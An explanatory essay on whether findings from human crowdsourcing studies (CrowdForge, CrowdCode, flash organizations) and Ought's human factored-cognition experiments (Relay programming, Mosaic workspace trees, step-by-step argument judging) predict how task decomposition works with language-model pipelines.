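# Do the results of human crowdsourcing predict how factored cognition works with language models?

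## What is factored cognition, and why compare it with crowdsourcing?

Factored cognition is the idea that a group can solve a hard thinking task by splitting it into small sub-tasks, each of which a worker can solve without knowing the whole task. The term comes from Ought, a research nonprofit that took up the idea in 2018. Ought's motive was AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. If long reasoning breaks down into short steps, a person can check each step and a machine can learn to do it.

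In 2018 no machine could take such steps on open-ended questions, so Ought ran its first tests with people. Crowdsourcing means handing work to many people recruited online, and its researchers had already spent years studying how much strangers can achieve together when each sees only a fragment of the task. In both lines of work, people lost context, made slow progress and needed costly checking. Language models can now do the short steps, and developers chain model calls much as crowdsourcing researchers chained people's work. How far the human results apply to these chains depends on what caused those results.

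### Microtasks and workflows

Suppose a plumber has 400 paper receipts and wants a table of the year's spending. She photographs them and posts the job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market where people do small tasks for small payments. For each task, a worker sees one photograph and types in the date and the total. This is a microtask, a piece of work that takes seconds or minutes and comes with little or no context. The plumber may want two people to read each receipt, another to settle disagreements, and someone else to sort the purchases into categories such as tools and fuel. Her plan for which sub-tasks to run, in what order, and how to combine their outputs is called a workflow.

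The typing will probably go well, because everything the worker needs is in the photograph. The sorting is harder, because a garden hose might be equipment or a private purchase, and a stranger can't tell which. The plumber could write a page of guidance about her business, but every worker would then have to read it before doing a task worth a few cents. "Context" here means everything a worker can see when doing a sub-task, and supplying more of it takes extra work.

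### Ought's scheme

Ought had harder questions in mind than tasks involving receipts. Its examples in *What we do and why* (2019) include which policies would curb climate change and what career a person should pursue. Ought (2018) described the project as an attempt to answer difficult questions by dividing the work among individual agents "who don't know the big picture".

Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, starts from a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes and a computer, which is enough to look up some facts and weigh a few considerations but not to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. The person then gets 100 assistants, all copies of that person and just as able and motivated. Each assistant also has fifteen minutes, but runs so fast that its answers come back at once. Every assistant then gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on. The question is what such a tree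 of people could do, and what it could not do however large it grew.

To try this with real people, Ought designed the workspace, a screen that holds one question. The person who opens it can write notes, ask sub-questions or reply. Each sub-question opens a new workspace for somebody else, who can ask further sub-questions, so the work grows into a tree with the original question at its root. Each workspace has a budget that its user can divide among the sub-questions. Questions pass down the tree and answers pass up, but workspaces are otherwise isolated, and nobody needs to see the rest of the tree.

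Ought's 2018 design allowed about fifteen minutes per workspace. Its Relay experiment, in which programmers took turns at a single problem, allowed ten minutes, and most of its early tree experiments allowed only 90 seconds. The limit is meant to keep participants from building up much private understanding, so that whatever the group learns has to be written down. A model can learn from a written record of steps, but it has much less to learn from if the crucial step is something a participant came to understand over a week and never wrote down.

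But plain text would fail for any question about a large document. To ask why the protagonist of a novel crashes the car, a worker would have to paste the whole novel into the question. Ought addressed this with pointers, which are references to a document or a list that a worker can pass along unopened or open one part at a time. A worker might receive an instruction and a pointer to a list of chapters, then give the instruction and the first chapter to one colleague and the rest of the list to another, without reading any of the novel.

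A simple example of decomposition comes from one of Ought's practice questions: how many cells are there in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a species of frog? One worker estimates the volume of the frog, another estimates the volume of one of its cells, and the person who asked for the estimates divides the first by the second. The worker estimating the cell's volume does not need to know what the estimate is for.

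### The factored cognition hypothesis

The factored cognition hypothesis, which Ought set out to test, is that people can solve a complex cognitive task by splitting it recursively into self-contained, understandable pieces, each easier to solve than the whole task. A piece is self-contained if someone who has never heard of the larger task can solve it. Ordinary division of labour doesn't require this. An engineer who designs only the brakes still knows that she is working on a car, whereas someone solving a self-contained piece of a physics problem might not know that the problem involves physics.

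In one sense, the scheme can do anything a computer can. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, showed this with the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. He worked through two tiny programs by asking and answering questions, and the software stored his steps. Those steps were then enough to run every other program in the language. So if factored cognition fails on a problem, the reason is that people working in short, isolated stretches cannot come up with the necessary procedure, not that the tree cannot carry it out.

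Ought expected this to be hardest where people normally learn over time. A student halfway through a mathematics textbook has already solved many easier problems and picked up concepts from them. No worker in the tree has read the first half. The group would have to replace that gradual, mostly unspoken learning with something written down, and Ought admitted that it did not quite know how. It proposed experiments with the kind of puzzle that people give up on at night and solve in the shower the next morning, and with fact-checking, where people seem to weigh evidence by rules of thumb they struggle to put into words.

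### Amplification and HCH

Amplification means making a worker more capable by letting it delegate sub-questions to copies of itself. Giving the person 100 assistants is one step of amplification. Further steps soon become unaffordable, because two levels of assistants require 10,100 people and three require more than a million.

Iterated amplification, a training method that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed, gets round this by never running the full tree. In the notation of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Amp(M) stands for a human answering a question with access to a model M. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M). If the imitation is good, the new model does in one call what previously took a human and several calls. The human then consults the new model, and the training starts again:

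M₍ₖ₊₁₎ is trained to imitate Amp(Mₖ).

If the human consults the model *b* times per question, then after *k* rounds the model approximates a tree with about *b*ᵏ workers on its lowest level, although nobody has run a tree more than one level deep. The method doesn't need an outside score for right answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) showed that the method can learn complex behaviour in algorithmic environments. Researchers already know a good decomposition for problems of that kind, so the result left open whether one exists for open-ended thinking.

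HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the ideal version. Christiano made the definition circular on purpose. A man named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. In the notation above, HCH is the point where another round of training changes nothing, because M already equals Amp(M). Nobody can build HCH, but it is useful for separating the worry about whether the endless tree would be capable and safe from the worry about whether a trained model would come close enough to it. Much also depends on who the humans in the tree are and what instructions they follow. William Saunders, who worked with Ought, later distinguished three readings of HCH that differ on this.

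### Why people stood in for models

The reason Ought gave in 2019 was that machine learning could not yet do open-ended reasoning. Ought's trials support this. It built a system on GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. The system split multi-step factual questions into sub-questions, submitted these to Google and combined the results, and it answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On estimation questions like the one about the frog, the model's predictions matched the human decomposition steps 15% of the time.

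In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then researchers at OpenAI, made a more general case for using people in place of machines. They argued that some problems with human judgement may appear only in realistic conversation about questions of value, while the machine learning of the time was largely limited to games and other simple settings. If people can play the machines' part, researchers don't need to wait for better systems. Irving and Askell compared this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique in human-computer interaction research, in which a hidden person operates what looks like a working program. In their experiments, however, participants would know that a person was playing the machine's part.

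Ought also planned to have people teach the model. It would record them taking short, explicit steps, train the model to imitate those steps, and gradually let it replace them in the tree. The human experiments were therefore close to a trial of the eventual system, because a model that faithfully copied ten-minute human steps would have the same abilities and limits as those steps.

Today's language models were instead trained mainly on general text, with further training on tasks and feedback, and hardly at all on records of people in workspaces. By 2022, Ought's *Factored Cognition* tutorial was teaching readers to write "recipes", programs that specify how to break down a task for language models. The workers in these programs are model workers, each a single call to a language model. Because these models weren't trained to imitate Ought's participants, the design no longer ensures that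 results about people carry over to them, and anyone who wants to use such a result has to argue that it applies.

### How Ought's scheme differs from crowdsourcing

Ought itself thought the resemblance to crowdsourcing superficial, for two reasons.

On Mechanical Turk, someone outside the crowd usually designs the workflow in advance, as the plumber did. In Ought's scheme, the workers decide how to split the question, which is a large part of the thinking. The speaker in Microsoft Research's *Crowds, Computation, and the Future of Work* (2019) attributed much of crowdsourcing's weakness on complex goals to the inflexibility of the workflows it relies on. If that is right, disappointing crowd results may be due more to rigid plans than to any limit on decomposition. But an outside designer can also make the crowd look more capable than it is, because a good designer understands the whole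 problem and has done the hardest part of the work before the first microtask goes out.

Pipelines, which are workflows with model workers, divide in much the same way. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a 2025 survey, distinguishes decomposition by human designers alone from decomposition with a model's help. One of its examples of the human-only kind splits software development into fixed stages of design, coding, code completion, review and testing. A fixed plan saves the model from having to plan and makes results less variable, but it cannot adapt to the particular input (*Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, 2025). Crowdsourcing is the closer precedent for pipelines with a fixed plan, while Ought's experiments are closer to those in which a model chooses its own sub-questions.

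Ought's other reason was that Wikipedia contributors can spend years learning a subject, while its own participants had only minutes, so Wikipedia's success does not show that short, isolated contributions can be combined successfully. Niki Kittur, a crowdsourcing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described relying on one person to hold the big picture as a bottleneck that had largely limited crowdsourcing to simple tasks. He said Wikipedia had this problem too, because it was losing core editors faster than it could replace them. Language models do not fit neatly into the contrast between Wikipedia's contributors and Ought's participants, because a model may be given only a single sub-question but has more general knowledge to apply to it than any volunteer could.

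Even so, crowdsourcing provides a lot of evidence about people who work on small parts of a larger task, and Ought considered it a useful source of insight.

### From people to models

A limit seen in people predicts a limit in models only if its cause is also present in models. For example, a participant might spend eight of her ten minutes reading other people's notes. If this is because people read slowly, a model that can read the notes in seconds will not have the same problem. Another participant might answer wrongly because the sub-question left out a fact he needed. A model given that sub-question will also answer wrongly unless it can guess the fact. Both cases may be counted as the same failure of decomposition in the final results.

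Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, made a similar distinction in a 2019 talk on delegating work to experts. Some difficulties arise only with human experts, who know different things from one another and care about more than money, while others, such as the choice of architecture and training data, arise only with machines. He wanted to study the difficulties common to both.

The hard part is usually establishing why an experiment succeeded or failed. In Relay, Ought found that some participants could not have solved the problems even on their own, so it was difficult to attribute the failures to decomposition. The cause of a success also affects whether it will carry over to models. A group of people may reach the right answer by majority vote because its members make different mistakes, and voting will help models as much only if their mistakes differ too.

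It also matters which claim the human results are meant to support. "Factored cognition works" can mean any of the following:

- Decomposition works at all: with enough workers and time, the tree reaches a good answer.
- Decomposition beats one worker left alone, in quality or in cost.
- Decomposition is safe: the answer serves the person who asked, even if some workers are mistaken or hostile.

The same evidence can support one of these claims and count against another. A tree that reaches the right answer slowly shows that decomposition can work, but it counts against the claim that decomposition beats a single worker. How much the slowness matters depends on the use. Ought accepted trees that would take a huge amount of work because it never meant to run them in full. It expected that a trained model would eventually reproduce their answers with much less work. By contrast, a company that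 runs a pipeline for its customers pays for every call.

Testing whether factored cognition is safe requires a different kind of evidence. Ought hoped that if people endorsed each step in a system, any bad outcome would have to result from a series of steps they had approved, though it said this was far from a guarantee. Experiments in which volunteers cooperate to solve a puzzle reveal little about this, since none of them is trying to mislead the others. Ought therefore included deception in its 2019 experiments, in which one expert answered honestly and another was assigned to trick the judge.

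## What did crowdsourcing research find about splitting up complex work?

In 2010, the most common payment on Mechanical Turk was three cents, and one task rarely depended on another. Over the next several years, crowdsourcing researchers tried to have online workers produce articles, designs and software. They had the most success when someone could write down the steps before the work began.

### Articles and car charts

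CrowdForge, a system that Kittur and his colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon, uses three kinds of sub-task. In a partition task, a worker splits up the job, for instance by outlining an article. In a map task, a worker handles one part, such as finding one fact for a heading. In a reduce task, a worker merges the results, for instance by turning the facts under a heading into a paragraph. The workers choose the headings, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance how many map tasks there will be. But the designer still fixes the order of the stages.

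Kittur's group used this scheme to produce five short articles about New York City. Each took 36 sub-tasks on average and cost $3.26. The group also paid eight people about the same, $3.05 each, to write a whole article alone. Fifteen other workers then rated each article on five-point scales. The crowd's articles averaged 4.01 and the solo articles 3.75, while the Simple English Wikipedia entry scored 3.95. The crowd's articles were also longer and varied less in quality.

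With only 13 articles, this is weak evidence that the crowd wrote better. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would still appear about one time in twenty. The reason for the gap matters more here. Kittur's group had separated research from writing because a researched paragraph was more work than people on Mechanical Turk would do for the money. The crowd then filled in a chart comparing family cars through 54 tasks, for $3.70 in total. No one would make such a chart alone, even for more than that. Splitting the job overcame people's reluctance to do a lot of work for little pay, which is different from enabling them to do something beyond their ability.

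One of the five articles suffered from a poor outline, which later workers filled in. Kittur's group tested whether having a worker combine several outlines would help. They took 20 outlines for an article on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and gave each of 20 new workers a random set of three to merge. Raters preferred the merged outline in 61% of pairings with an original. Fewer of the merged outlines were bad, but each required one worker to merge it in addition to the three who had written its sources.

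### Whole tasks against microtasks

*Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015) compared doing arithmetic, sorting and transcription as whole tasks and as microtasks. The microtasks took longer in total but produced better results. People also had a better experience with them, and the split work may have held up better when interrupted.

Sorting shows why splitting a job into microtasks can make it take longer. Suppose someone has to rank 20 photographs from best to worst. As microtasks, the job becomes a series of questions about which of two photographs is better. Each question is easy, and interruptions do little harm because answering one question doesn't require remembering the last. But 20 photographs make 190 pairs, and even a good sorting procedure may need about 62 comparisons. Someone who can see all the photographs at once can immediately put the obviously bad ones at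 the end.

The result is encouraging for factored cognition because it suggests that smaller steps can improve accuracy even when nobody is short of time. But in all three tasks, a designer can plan every step in advance. Someone adding up a column of numbers, for example, won't discover partway through that the task is different from what they expected. The experiment therefore supports splitting up work when people already know how to split it. It leaves open whether people can find a good way to split an unfamiliar problem.

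### Seeing earlier answers

A designer also has to decide whether workers should see each other's answers. In *Programming with Human Computation*, Little (2011) tested two kinds of workflow on Mechanical Turk. In the iterative kind, each worker sees earlier work and tries to improve on it. In the parallel kind, the same number of people work alone, and the program combines their answers or picks one. Since the number of tasks is the same, the comparison isolates the effect of seeing earlier work.

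Little had workers describe 30 images, with a vote after each round on whether the new description should replace the previous best. After six rounds, descriptions written iteratively averaged 7.9 out of 10, and those written in parallel averaged 7.4. Little attributed the improvement to length, because workers could add to the existing description and raters tended to prefer longer ones.

The results were more mixed when workers had to invent company names. Those who saw earlier suggestions produced better names on average, often by adapting ones they liked. But the best names seemed to come from people working alone, whose suggestions varied more in quality. Showing workers each other's ideas is therefore a good way to get a list of decent names, but might not be the best way to get a single excellent one.

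With blurry text, Little found no significant difference in accuracy between the iterative and parallel workflows. In the iterative one, workers were reluctant to change earlier guesses that fitted together, even when the guesses were wrong. In one parallel run, a worker correctly read a word as "entertaining", but others wrote "Aeroplane" and "advertising". Since there was no majority, the program chose at random and picked "Aeroplane".

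An earlier worker's contribution therefore helps most when it is incomplete and later workers can see what to add, but it can do harm if it is wrong and looks finished. Agreement among workers is also weaker evidence that an answer is right if they have all seen the same guess.

### Who makes the plan?

In 2012, Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann presented Turkomatic, which let the crowd plan its own workflow. This makes it a closer precedent for Ought's trees than CrowdForge is. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) cites it as an example of how such planning goes wrong. Workers do not always have the context they need to plan well, and they may make inconsistent or illogical changes that miss the goal. This is partly because microtasks are designed to be done without the overview that planning requires.

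Researchers could also keep the fixed plan and hire better workers. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* describes teams of specialists who work through a sequence of linked tasks. They produced design prototypes, courses and animations in half the work time of traditional self-managed teams. But in *In A Flash*, a set of slides from 2017, Michael Bernstein, a Stanford researcher who worked on flash teams, wrote that the teams could make a quick prototype or improve an interface, but could not engineer software or design a product. He said that he and his colleagues could not structure the work enough for software to manage it without constraining it too much.

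The flash organizations project also began with fixed workflows. In pilots, expert teams using them "kept failing" at open-ended goals. Valentine and colleagues explain that nobody could fully break those goals down in advance. The workers were specialists, so low skill is unlikely to explain the failures.

Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argued in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that fixed workflows in general constrain complex work. The difficulty is partly that a plan written at the start cannot include what people learn later. 1cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, a short set of study notes on complex crowd work, adds that workers may see a better option but have no way to switch to it. It also says that because each person can finish a step alone, people think about their own step and not about the final product. Workers can therefore keep completing the steps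 as written after the goal has changed or turned out to be mistaken.

Flash organizations give people roles instead of fixed steps. A leader might hire an Android developer and an interface designer from the freelance marketplace Upwork and put each in charge of a team. Anyone can propose changes to the tasks, roles or hierarchy by editing a copy of the current plan, and the person one level up accepts or rejects them.

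Valentine and colleagues gave three outside leaders a budget and six weeks each. One wanted a storytelling card game, another wanted a web portal for planning company workshops, and the third, a medical student, wanted a tablet application that ambulance crews could use to report injuries on the way to the hospital. When the student showed an early version to users, he learned from their feedback that the design didn't suit the most serious cases. He sketched a new design, and his team leads added 15 tasks to carry it out.

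All three projects reached their goals, and expert reviewers rated the results acceptable. In total, 93 workers spent 3,261 hours on 639 tasks, at a cost of about $89,000. They made 566 changes to the plans, and team leads proposed 68% of them.

Valentine and colleagues only set out to show that such projects were possible, so their study had no comparison group. It is hard to tell how much the freedom to reorganise contributed, because the workers had also passed a skills test, earned professional wages and could talk to each other. The failed pilots, the nearest thing to a comparison, suggest that skill alone wasn't enough.

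Even so, this success offers little support for factored cognition, because the researchers had largely given up on small, self-contained pieces. The median task lasted about three hours. New workers learned what the whole project was for and which tasks came before and after their own, and leaders often rehired people who already knew the project.

### Programming in microtasks

In *Microtask Programming*, LaToza, Towne and colleagues (2014) tried to keep the pieces of work small while letting the plan change. Software is a demanding test because its parts depend on one another, so a wrong assumption in one can break several others. The researchers started from a limitation of CrowdForge. Programmers discover which functions a program needs as they write it, so nobody can list them all in advance.

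In their system, CrowdCode, each microtask concerns one function or one test. Suppose a worker is writing the function that decides whether a move in checkers is legal, and she needs to know whether a square is occupied. She leaves a one-line request in her code. Someone else then checks whether a suitable function already exists. If not, another worker describes a new one, and others write and test it. If its description later changes, the system creates tasks to update whatever depends on it.

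Debugging is harder to split up, because the cause of a failure may lie in a function the worker can't see. CrowdCode lets her enter the value the other function should have returned and check whether her own function then works. Her correction becomes a test of the other function, which another worker can repair. The crowd can therefore trace a fault through several functions even though nobody looks at more than one.

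Twelve people used CrowdCode to program the rules of checkers. All had or were pursuing graduate degrees in computer science or related fields, and all had worked as software developers. In 14.25 person-hours they completed 265 microtasks and wrote 480 lines of code and 61 tests, but they did not finish the game. Nobody wrote the same program alone for comparison, and faults in CrowdCode also slowed people down, so the study doesn't show how much time the splitting added. LaToza and colleagues thought that their method probably produced less per hour than ordinary programming. Some of the extra work was searching for existing functions. Participants completed 30 of these searches at an average of 1.84 minutes each, or about 55 minutes in total. Someone who already knew the code would have needed much less time.

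The person requesting the program had to define its data types, the shared formats for things like a board or a move, before the crowd began. Designing them well takes an understanding of the whole program, and changing one can mean changing every function and test that uses it.

Mistakes in shared descriptions still caused problems. Some workers specified plain text where a function needed one of the predefined types. The workers who wrote the tests could not request a correction, so they had to write tests with the wrong type. LaToza and colleagues concluded that workers must be able to correct anything another worker has produced.

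Participants disagreed about the narrow view. One liked having less to keep in mind, but others found the restriction a burden and wanted to know more about the state of the program. Most thought more communication would help them work better. CrowdCode did include a group chat for tasks that lacked necessary information, but its designers recognised that this would not work for a very large crowd.

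### Five causes of failure

Missing context is the easiest cause to confuse with the others. Kittur's group had workers turn a scientific paper about popularity in an online music market into news copy. None of the resulting openings or research descriptions mentioned an important finding, that songs' popularity was highly unpredictable. One of the music paper's authors remarked that many professional reporters had missed the same point, so the omission may not have been due to workers seeing only parts of the paper. A better test is to give workers the missing information and see whether the error goes away.

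Some context is also hard to put into a task description. Bernstein reported an experiment in which Mechanical Turk teams wrote advertisements. By the fifth task, teams that had stayed together wrote advertisements with twice the click-through rate of those from teams whose members changed every round. The teams that stayed together had presumably learned something about working with each other that a newcomer could not get from the instructions.

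Interdependent parts can cause trouble even when everyone has all the available information. In the card game project, twelve poets wrote short poems for the cards. The leaders then realised they wanted a consistent tone and hired another poet to make the poems a coherent set. Showing each poet the instructions for every other card would not have solved this, because the tone depended on poems that nobody had written yet. Someone had to choose the tone first or revise the poems afterwards.

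Teams that fix a plan too early finish it before they have the information they need. The leader of the workshop portal project asked colleagues to try a prototype, and their feedback changed the requirements. The team had to rebuild part of the interface with different tools, and it later reduced the scope to stay within budget and on schedule. The leader could not have known how people would react to a prototype before it existed, although more careful planning might have prevented some of these problems, and some workers wished that the leaders had planned more.

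Low effort or skill limited the work people did on Mechanical Turk. Kittur's group first gave workers the full music paper and asked for the single most important thing a general reader should know, but this was too much for one task. The group got usable answers after it gave workers the abstract and an example of what it wanted. Quality still varied widely, with ratings for the news openings ranging from 1.25 to 6.25 on a seven-point scale. A more capable or more patient worker might not have needed a smaller task. The CrowdCode study suggests that better workers would not remove the other causes, since its participants were trained programmers and still had trouble with context and dependencies.

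Checking and coordination also take work, and their cost depends on the size of the pieces. Suppose a job contains *W* minutes of productive work, which a designer cuts into *n* equal pieces. Each worker needs *c* minutes to understand a piece, and *r* workers do every piece so that their answers can be compared. The total labour is then

*r*(*W* + *nc*).

If all the workers start at once, the job takes *W*/*n* + *c* minutes. With two hours of productive work and two minutes of reading per piece, ten pieces take 140 minutes of labour and finish in 14 minutes. Sixty pieces finish in four minutes but take 240 minutes of labour, because the reading needed to understand the job is repeated for every piece. If three people do each of the sixty pieces, the labour rises to 720 minutes, six times the original two hours. Merging the answers would add more.

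### Predictions for any decomposed workforce

If these explanations are right, the same patterns should appear wherever workers handle small parts of a larger job:

1. Jobs whose steps are known in advance should split well. The results should be better and more consistent than those of one worker, though the total labour will usually be greater.
2. Splitting should help most when a single worker can't or won't do the whole job. As individual workers become more capable and willing, the benefit should shrink, and the cost of coordination may eventually outweigh it.
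3. If a sub-task leaves out a necessary fact, giving it to more workers should help little unless some of them can guess the fact. Supplying the fact should help much more.
4. A mistake in an outline or shared definition should do more damage than a similar mistake near the end. The damage should be smaller if later workers can send the faulty part back.
5. Fixed plans should fail when the goal changes, even if the workers are skilled. Letting workers revise the plan should help only if they can see the goal and the current state of the work.
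6. Showing workers earlier answers should raise average quality but reduce variety. Where a wrong answer looks plausible, independent attempts should be safer.
7. As the pieces get smaller, reading, merging and checking should take up a growing share of the labour. Below some size, it should be cheaper to give the whole job to one worker.

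## What happened when people tried factored cognition?

Crowdsourcing researchers mostly split up work to produce a finished article or program, but Ought wanted to learn about the splitting itself. Between 2018 and 2020, it had people take turns working on programming problems, answer questions in trees of workspaces, and judge arguments when each person saw only one step.

### A game for programmers

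In 2017 Buck Shlegeris, a programmer who had been reading Christiano's work on amplification, proposed a game called relay programming. The first player receives a hard programming problem by email and has ten minutes to write an email to the second player. The second player then has ten minutes to write to a third, and new players continue in this way until someone solves the problem.

Shlegeris imagined that a team would keep a list of jobs at the top of the email. The first player might think of three approaches and add a job for each, asking someone to investigate it and summarise how promising it seemed. Another job would be to read the summaries and pursue the best approach. Shlegeris did not know how much slower this would be than working alone. He guessed that building a user interface would take less than twice as long, because the steps come in an obvious order. But he doubted that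 any number of ten-minute turns would let him translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French.

Shlegeris's example came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. The cube of 345 is 41,063,625, and rearranging its digits gives two other cubes. The problem asks for the smallest cube whose digits can form exactly five cubes, counting itself. He was 75% confident that he could solve it alone in five hours.

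Before anyone had played, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah predicted that the cube problem would take a relay more than 50 times as long as one person, or over 250 hours of work (1,500 turns). He suspected that the relay would never finish unless one of the players was an expert who could solve the problem in a single turn. He admitted that he might be failing to imagine clever strategies, but he thought these would take a long time to develop. He was more hopeful about a 45-minute problem, because the fifth player might ignore the first four, work out the answer and explain the method for others to program.

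### Four solutions in 48 hours

Ought ran the game from September to November 2018, with easier problems. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, replaced the emails with a shared document for notes and an online code editor. Ought expected each problem to take a player working alone between 20 and 90 minutes. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Project Euler checks answers automatically, so nobody had to judge whether a relay had succeeded.

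The players were 103 volunteer programmers, including people from OpenAI and Ought. They worked for 48 hours in total and started 40 problems, of which only 25 had chains of more than five people. They solved four problems. Low pay is a poor explanation for their difficulties because they were volunteers, unlike CrowdForge's workers, who had been reluctant to do much for a few cents.

Some relays went much as Shlegeris had hoped. On a problem called Prize Strings, three short contributions built on one another and led to the right answer. Another problem, A Scoop of Blancmange, still counted as unsolved after 13 contributions because the answer was off by 0.00000001. Seven people made significant progress on Empty Chairs but didn't finish it.

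### How much slower was the relay?

Ought published times for ten of the 40 problems, including the four solved ones, with an estimate of how long each would take one person. The four solved problems took 240 minutes by relay, 1.7 times the estimated 141 minutes for one person. The six unsolved problems had already taken 1,230 minutes, 4.8 times the estimated 255 minutes for one person. Dividing all 48 hours by the four solutions gives 12 hours per solution, which is 18 times the average solo estimate of about 40 minutes for the ten problems.

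The ratios differ so much because they count different work, and none measures the slowdown cleanly. The 1.7 leaves out every relay that failed. The 4.8 is a minimum, since the unsolved problems needed more time and might never have been finished. For the four solutions, the 18 also counts all the time players spent on the other 36 problems, many of which they barely tried. The problems outside Ought's ten got about 47 minutes each on average, and a good programmer who stopped after 47 minutes would probably have left many of them unsolved too.

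All the ratios except the 12 hours also depend on solo times that Ought estimated, because it had no comparison group working alone. Most players also had little practice. A slightly earlier count by Ought (2018) gives 281 turns by 98 people, an average of fewer than three each, and a small group did much of the work. Players usually needed several turns to learn to leave the next person in a better position instead of pushing for the answer themselves, so many stopped at about the point where they might have become useful.

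Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on Project Euler problems than one person working alone. The numbers support that conclusion, but they can't show how a practised team would have done.

### Ten-page notes and a one-line bug

One player later described opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten-minute turn, leaving no time for work. This reading time, *c* in the formula for crowd labour, could also keep growing, because each player added to what the next one had to read.

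The same player made the most progress when someone had left a task that was self-contained in Ought's sense. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Finding a bug was harder because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

Players noticed that the notes were getting in the way. They began to label their contributions and strike out old ones so that others could see what to skip, and on some problems they spent turns tidying the document. At least one team wrote down a plan to reserve certain turns for this. Ought also found it helpful for players to write tests for parts of the problem and keep a list of next steps, marking those that were too vague to start on.

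The longest chain had 41 players. Their problem, Pandigital Step Numbers, was to count the numbers below a certain size that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program kept a row of true-or-false values to record which digits had already appeared. One line wrongly marked a number's first digit as absent. The players made substantial progress, but the faulty line was still there when the chain ended, and it probably contributed to their failure.

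A program with this fault would miss 9,876,543,210, the smallest number that qualifies, because its only nine is the first digit. Someone who knew the problem well might have tested that number, but a newcomer had ten minutes to understand a long problem and a long program, and no particular reason to suspect that line.

Relay players were free to correct each other's work, as LaToza's group had recommended after CrowdCode, but they needed enough time to find the mistake. Having 41 people work on the code in turn was a much weaker check than having 41 people review it, because each player could spend the whole turn on something else and leave the old code to the next.

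Relay was also limited as a test of factored cognition because every player could see the whole problem and did not have to pass on self-contained pieces. It therefore tested short turns and written handovers more than it tested narrow context.

### Trees that would not finish

Mosaic, Ought's web application for running trees of isolated workspaces, did limit each participant to a narrow view. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions on it, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

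A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, which is at least six times as long. The groups finished only a few of the questions they tried, largely because the sessions ended after an hour. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It also thought that the questions probably did not involve the hardest part of factored cognition.

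Some of the trouble came from the rules. The usual limit of 90 seconds per workspace made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters of each. Participants also had no settled norms about whether to use their whole time budget or return the time they couldn't use well.

To finish more trees, Ought added "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit, who answered the less interesting sub-questions directly. This saved a lot of work but made success harder to interpret. A tree finished with oracles shows that decomposition worked on the branches people expanded, but the claim that it would have worked on the other branches rests on Ought's judgement.

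In March 2019, Ought changed the task so that participants decided which of two answers was better instead of producing one. Ought had found that producing answers to interesting questions required extremely large trees, while checking an answer is often easier, as with a Sudoku. It also wanted to use answers that experts or trained models could already give, without rebuilding them from small steps.

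In the new experiments, two experts read a music review and gave competing answers to a question about it. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six follow-up questions. Each follow-up also received two answers, and a different judge chose between them, asking further questions if necessary. The experts could argue as they liked, but they could not misquote the review or misstate where a quotation came from.

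These trees became large too. After more than two months, 22 people had completed 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions in one tree, but they had not answered its original question. Ought then tried a version in which the experts agreed on one path to explore and conceded everything else.

Ought had hoped that good ways of asking questions would emerge as people played and got feedback, but many of the strategies that emerged suited only the rules of the game or the music reviews. One approach asked experts to back each part of an answer with evidence, and another asked them what procedure the judge should follow, but none seemed sufficient alone. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in logic and probability, would have to work on strategies intensively. Ought's scheme leaves the decomposition to the workers, so their failure to find good general strategies was a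 more serious setback than slow trees. Turkomatic's crowd had also planned badly, but Ought's participants had months of play and feedback.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought removed much of this difficulty in its next experiment, published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Experts built the trees beforehand, and participants only had to judge the steps.

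An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One claim was that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim using smaller claims, each supported by short quotes, and a second expert chose quotes to undermine each step. Some judges saw one of the smaller claims with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the smaller claims were true.

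At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed, so one weak step was enough to reject it. It tried each claim at three depths:

- At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim.
- At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it.
- At depth 2, smaller claims stood between the quotes and the main claim, giving an average of 4.2 steps per tree.

The main analysis covers 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the main claim were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of 51 claims. Seeing evidence helped:

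| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

For each depth, Ought chose the way of combining judgements that accepted the most true claims, provided that more than 80% of the claims it accepted were true. At depth 2, this method accepted only one false claim but rejected more than half of the true ones. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate.

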